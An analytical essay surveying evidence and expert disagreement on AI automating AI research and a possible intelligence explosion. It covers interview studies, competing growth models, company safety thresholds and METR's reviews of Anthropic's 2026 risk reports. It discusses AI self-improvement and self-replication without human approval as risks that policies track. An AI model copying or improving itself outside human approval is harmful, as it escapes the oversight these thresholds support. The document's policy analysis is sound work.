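Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which models become very good at programming and from there good at AI research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Compute was the constraint they mentioned most often, coming up in 11 interviews.

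Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce any number of ideas. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. GPT-4.1's rise to 77 percent accuracy at predicting which method would win is some evidence against this, but that test didn't measure whether the model could spot the rare, very valuable idea.

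The main split was between company researchers and academics. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen the sceptics' earlier arguments fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and some participants noted that companies have to impress investors.

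Social pressure probably widens the gap. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, where leaders encourage discussion of self-improvement. In a university, raising the subject can get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one doctoral student put it. Company researchers also have better information, since they use models before the public can, but the interviews can't separate the effect of that information from that of the culture.

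The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' views into categories. Some counts also conflict. According to the abstract, 17 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but in the main text the count is only ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

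Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. One company researcher mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours and thought it might be five doublings away. Others mentioned an AI discovering new algorithms or training a model without human help. Little more than a year later, models had passed all of these milestones. The best had a time horizon of about a work week, had found new algorithms and could post-train small models by themselves, but experts still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

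### How the same evidence supports both sides

The Georgetown workshop of July 2025 helps explain why. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds:

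| Model | What happens to progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that compound | AI makes research 10 times as productive, then 100, then 1,000 | Almost nothing in the end |
| Gains that fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the results are too small to drive further gains | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the overall pace | The tasks that resist automation |
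| Expanding work | Progress may be very fast | New kinds of work that further progress turns out to need |

All four can look alike for a while. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research by doing half of the work in almost no time. If people must always do the other half, the pace stays at twice the original. If AI takes over half of the remaining work each year, the pace reaches four times the original after one year and eight times after two. Measuring the pace today would give the same result in both cases.

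People can also explain away evidence that doesn't fit their view. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. The rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may speed up the automation of the rest, or the tasks automated so far may be the ones that are easy to describe and check.

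In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and forecasts of a rapid takeoff, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding the other.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting research strategy. The time between the early steps might help predict when AI will reach the last one. At the time of the workshop, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. Researchers have since built several for proposing ideas, and models have done much worse on some of them than on engineering tests. This fits the slow view but doesn't rule out the fast one, under which engineering would also come first.

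Despite these differences, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. This is a weaker claim than it may seem, because someone could accept it whether they put the chance of an explosion at 2 percent or 60 percent.

### Three positions

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent case that an explosion could be close. The group of 22 includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible. Productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, but they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They also note that in some tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research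 projects by mid-2028.

Their best argument is that AI could do a growing share of AI research. In older feedback loops, such as the one in chip design, people still did much of the work, so each improvement sped up only part of the process. If AI does more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

They also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, which suggests that adding researchers could speed it up a lot. This argument is weaker because the two changes needn't have similar effects. Suppose every experiment needs one researcher and one chip, and a company has a thousand of each. Losing 900 researchers would cut the number of experiments by 90 percent, but adding 9,000 wouldn't increase it without more chips.

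The 22 signatures also shouldn't count as independent judgements, because the paper relies heavily on the published estimates of returns to research effort and on a few growth models, including one that two of its authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, helped write. Pachocki and Clark have probably seen more private evidence than most of the other signatories. Their agreement suggests that this evidence doesn't plainly contradict the paper, but readers can't tell how much it influenced them.

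Self-interest doesn't easily explain why senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the paper. AI companies could gain if people believe their products will soon do most research, but the paper also proposes measures that would burden both companies. It proposes that governments consider mandatory reporting, outside tests before companies use models internally, and inspectors inside some companies.

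In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. For example, if AI shortened the search for a new drug from four years to one month, but trials and approval still took eight years, the total would fall from 12 years to a little over 8. An even more capable AI could save at most another month unless it also sped up the trials.

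This position is about what happens after AI improves, so it is compatible with very fast progress inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The clearer disagreement is about how reassuring this is. Slow institutions delay benefits but not necessarily harms. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. Kapoor and colleagues would address such harms by making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected kind of defence.

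They announced their position alongside a new nonprofit, STABL, that will study the bottlenecks between AI capabilities and their effects, so they have a professional stake in those bottlenecks being important, much as researchers at AI risk organisations have a stake in the risks being serious.

Salvaggio doubts self-improvement on more basic grounds, arguing that a loop can't keep improving without varied signals from outside. The experiment in which models repeatedly criticised their own answers supports this, since without an outside check the models increasingly just reworded them. One of the company researchers interviewed likewise thought data might limit how far self-improvement can go.

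AI companies, however, don't run closed loops of this kind, because every experiment gives their models new information, such as how fast a program ran or how well a new model scored. Salvaggio's argument is stronger where these signals are too narrow. An agent that tests a thousand training methods on one benchmark learns a lot about that benchmark, but the results won't show that the benchmark leaves out something important. People, including millions of users, currently notice many such omissions. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI research can continue for long without outside input, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stall while companies keep collecting it.

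### How companies define the point of danger

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at which AI-driven research becomes a serious risk and calls for a stronger response. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether such "red lines" are a good idea. One of them, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the risk people are worried about.

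The table gives Anthropic's threshold from its July 2026 policy, as Cotra describes it. OpenAI's levels come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google's come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Either company may have changed the wording since.

| Threshold | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Met in November 2026 |
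| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra rated "High" in November 2026 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not reached |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
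| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

The status of Google's model comes from its model card, as quoted by FutureSearch. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google will report crossing a threshold by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent. The different verdicts don't necessarily mean that Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's. Google doesn't attach a number to its acceleration level, so it has to decide what counts as "substantially" faster. Anthropic also counts progress that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

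Even a numerical threshold depends on the choice of baseline. A company whose models are improving by 32 points a year on some index has reached a threshold of double its fastest earlier pace if that pace was 15 points a year, but if it was 18, the company would need 36. A short burst of earlier progress could make the difference, so the company has to judge which earlier periods count as "sustained".

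Self-replication used to be more prominent in these policies. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the company dropped that level in 2025. OpenAI moved replication to a list of risks it studies without formal thresholds.

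Copying contributes little to AI research, so it makes sense to separate the risk of self-replication from that of self-improvement, though not to drop replication altogether. An international statement from scientists who met in Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote, still treats the two together, saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

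Anthropic's reports from 2026 show how hard it is to apply such a threshold. In February, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

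METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It agreed because later tests, including its own, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. The July policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

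In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

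The public statement was defensible but misled readers about the distance to the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the true factor were exactly 2, even an unbiased estimate would fall below 2 about half the time.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

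The disagreement may come partly from comparing different things. Benzinga describes the August claim as comparing Anthropic's research with AI to the same research without it. The threshold compares overall progress with that of an earlier period and depends on whether AI is a plausible cause of the difference. METR estimates that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. So a company's rate of progress could double, mostly because of AI, even if AI alone would have less than doubled it.

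Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August if it already thought better models would soon push the pace past two. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment of the pace, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

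Anthropic announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by the people with the best information, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. It also doesn't show how much the company's view of its current models had changed since August.

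In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change their safety thresholds after crossing them without visible harm. A company may have good reasons to do this, since a threshold defined before anyone has experience with the models may turn out to be poorly chosen. But if the company redefines the threshold whenever it gets close, the threshold no longer constrains it.

### Interests and track records

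Anthropic has commercial reasons to report both faster and slower acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A report of rapid acceleration supports its case to investors. But crossing a safety threshold can bring extra obligations and public alarm, which is a reason to report a lower number. Companies that file to sell shares can also face lawsuits over risks they failed to disclose, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to announce the threshold too early rather than too late.

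Outside evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. METR saw far more private data for its assessment of the pace, published two weeks later, but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The public may have to take more findings on trust as evaluators see more private data.

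Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them. The redactions may well keep rivals from speeding up, which would also protect Anthropic's lead.

The experts' past forecasts would be a better guide than their affiliations, but few are precise enough to check. One comes from Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula both Kwa and Tadepalli use. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about 2 times. METR's staff were also surprised, which is some reason to think informed outsiders underestimated how quickly AI was speeding up research. But Greenblatt and METR's staff draw on much of the same public evidence, so their errors may have had the same cause.
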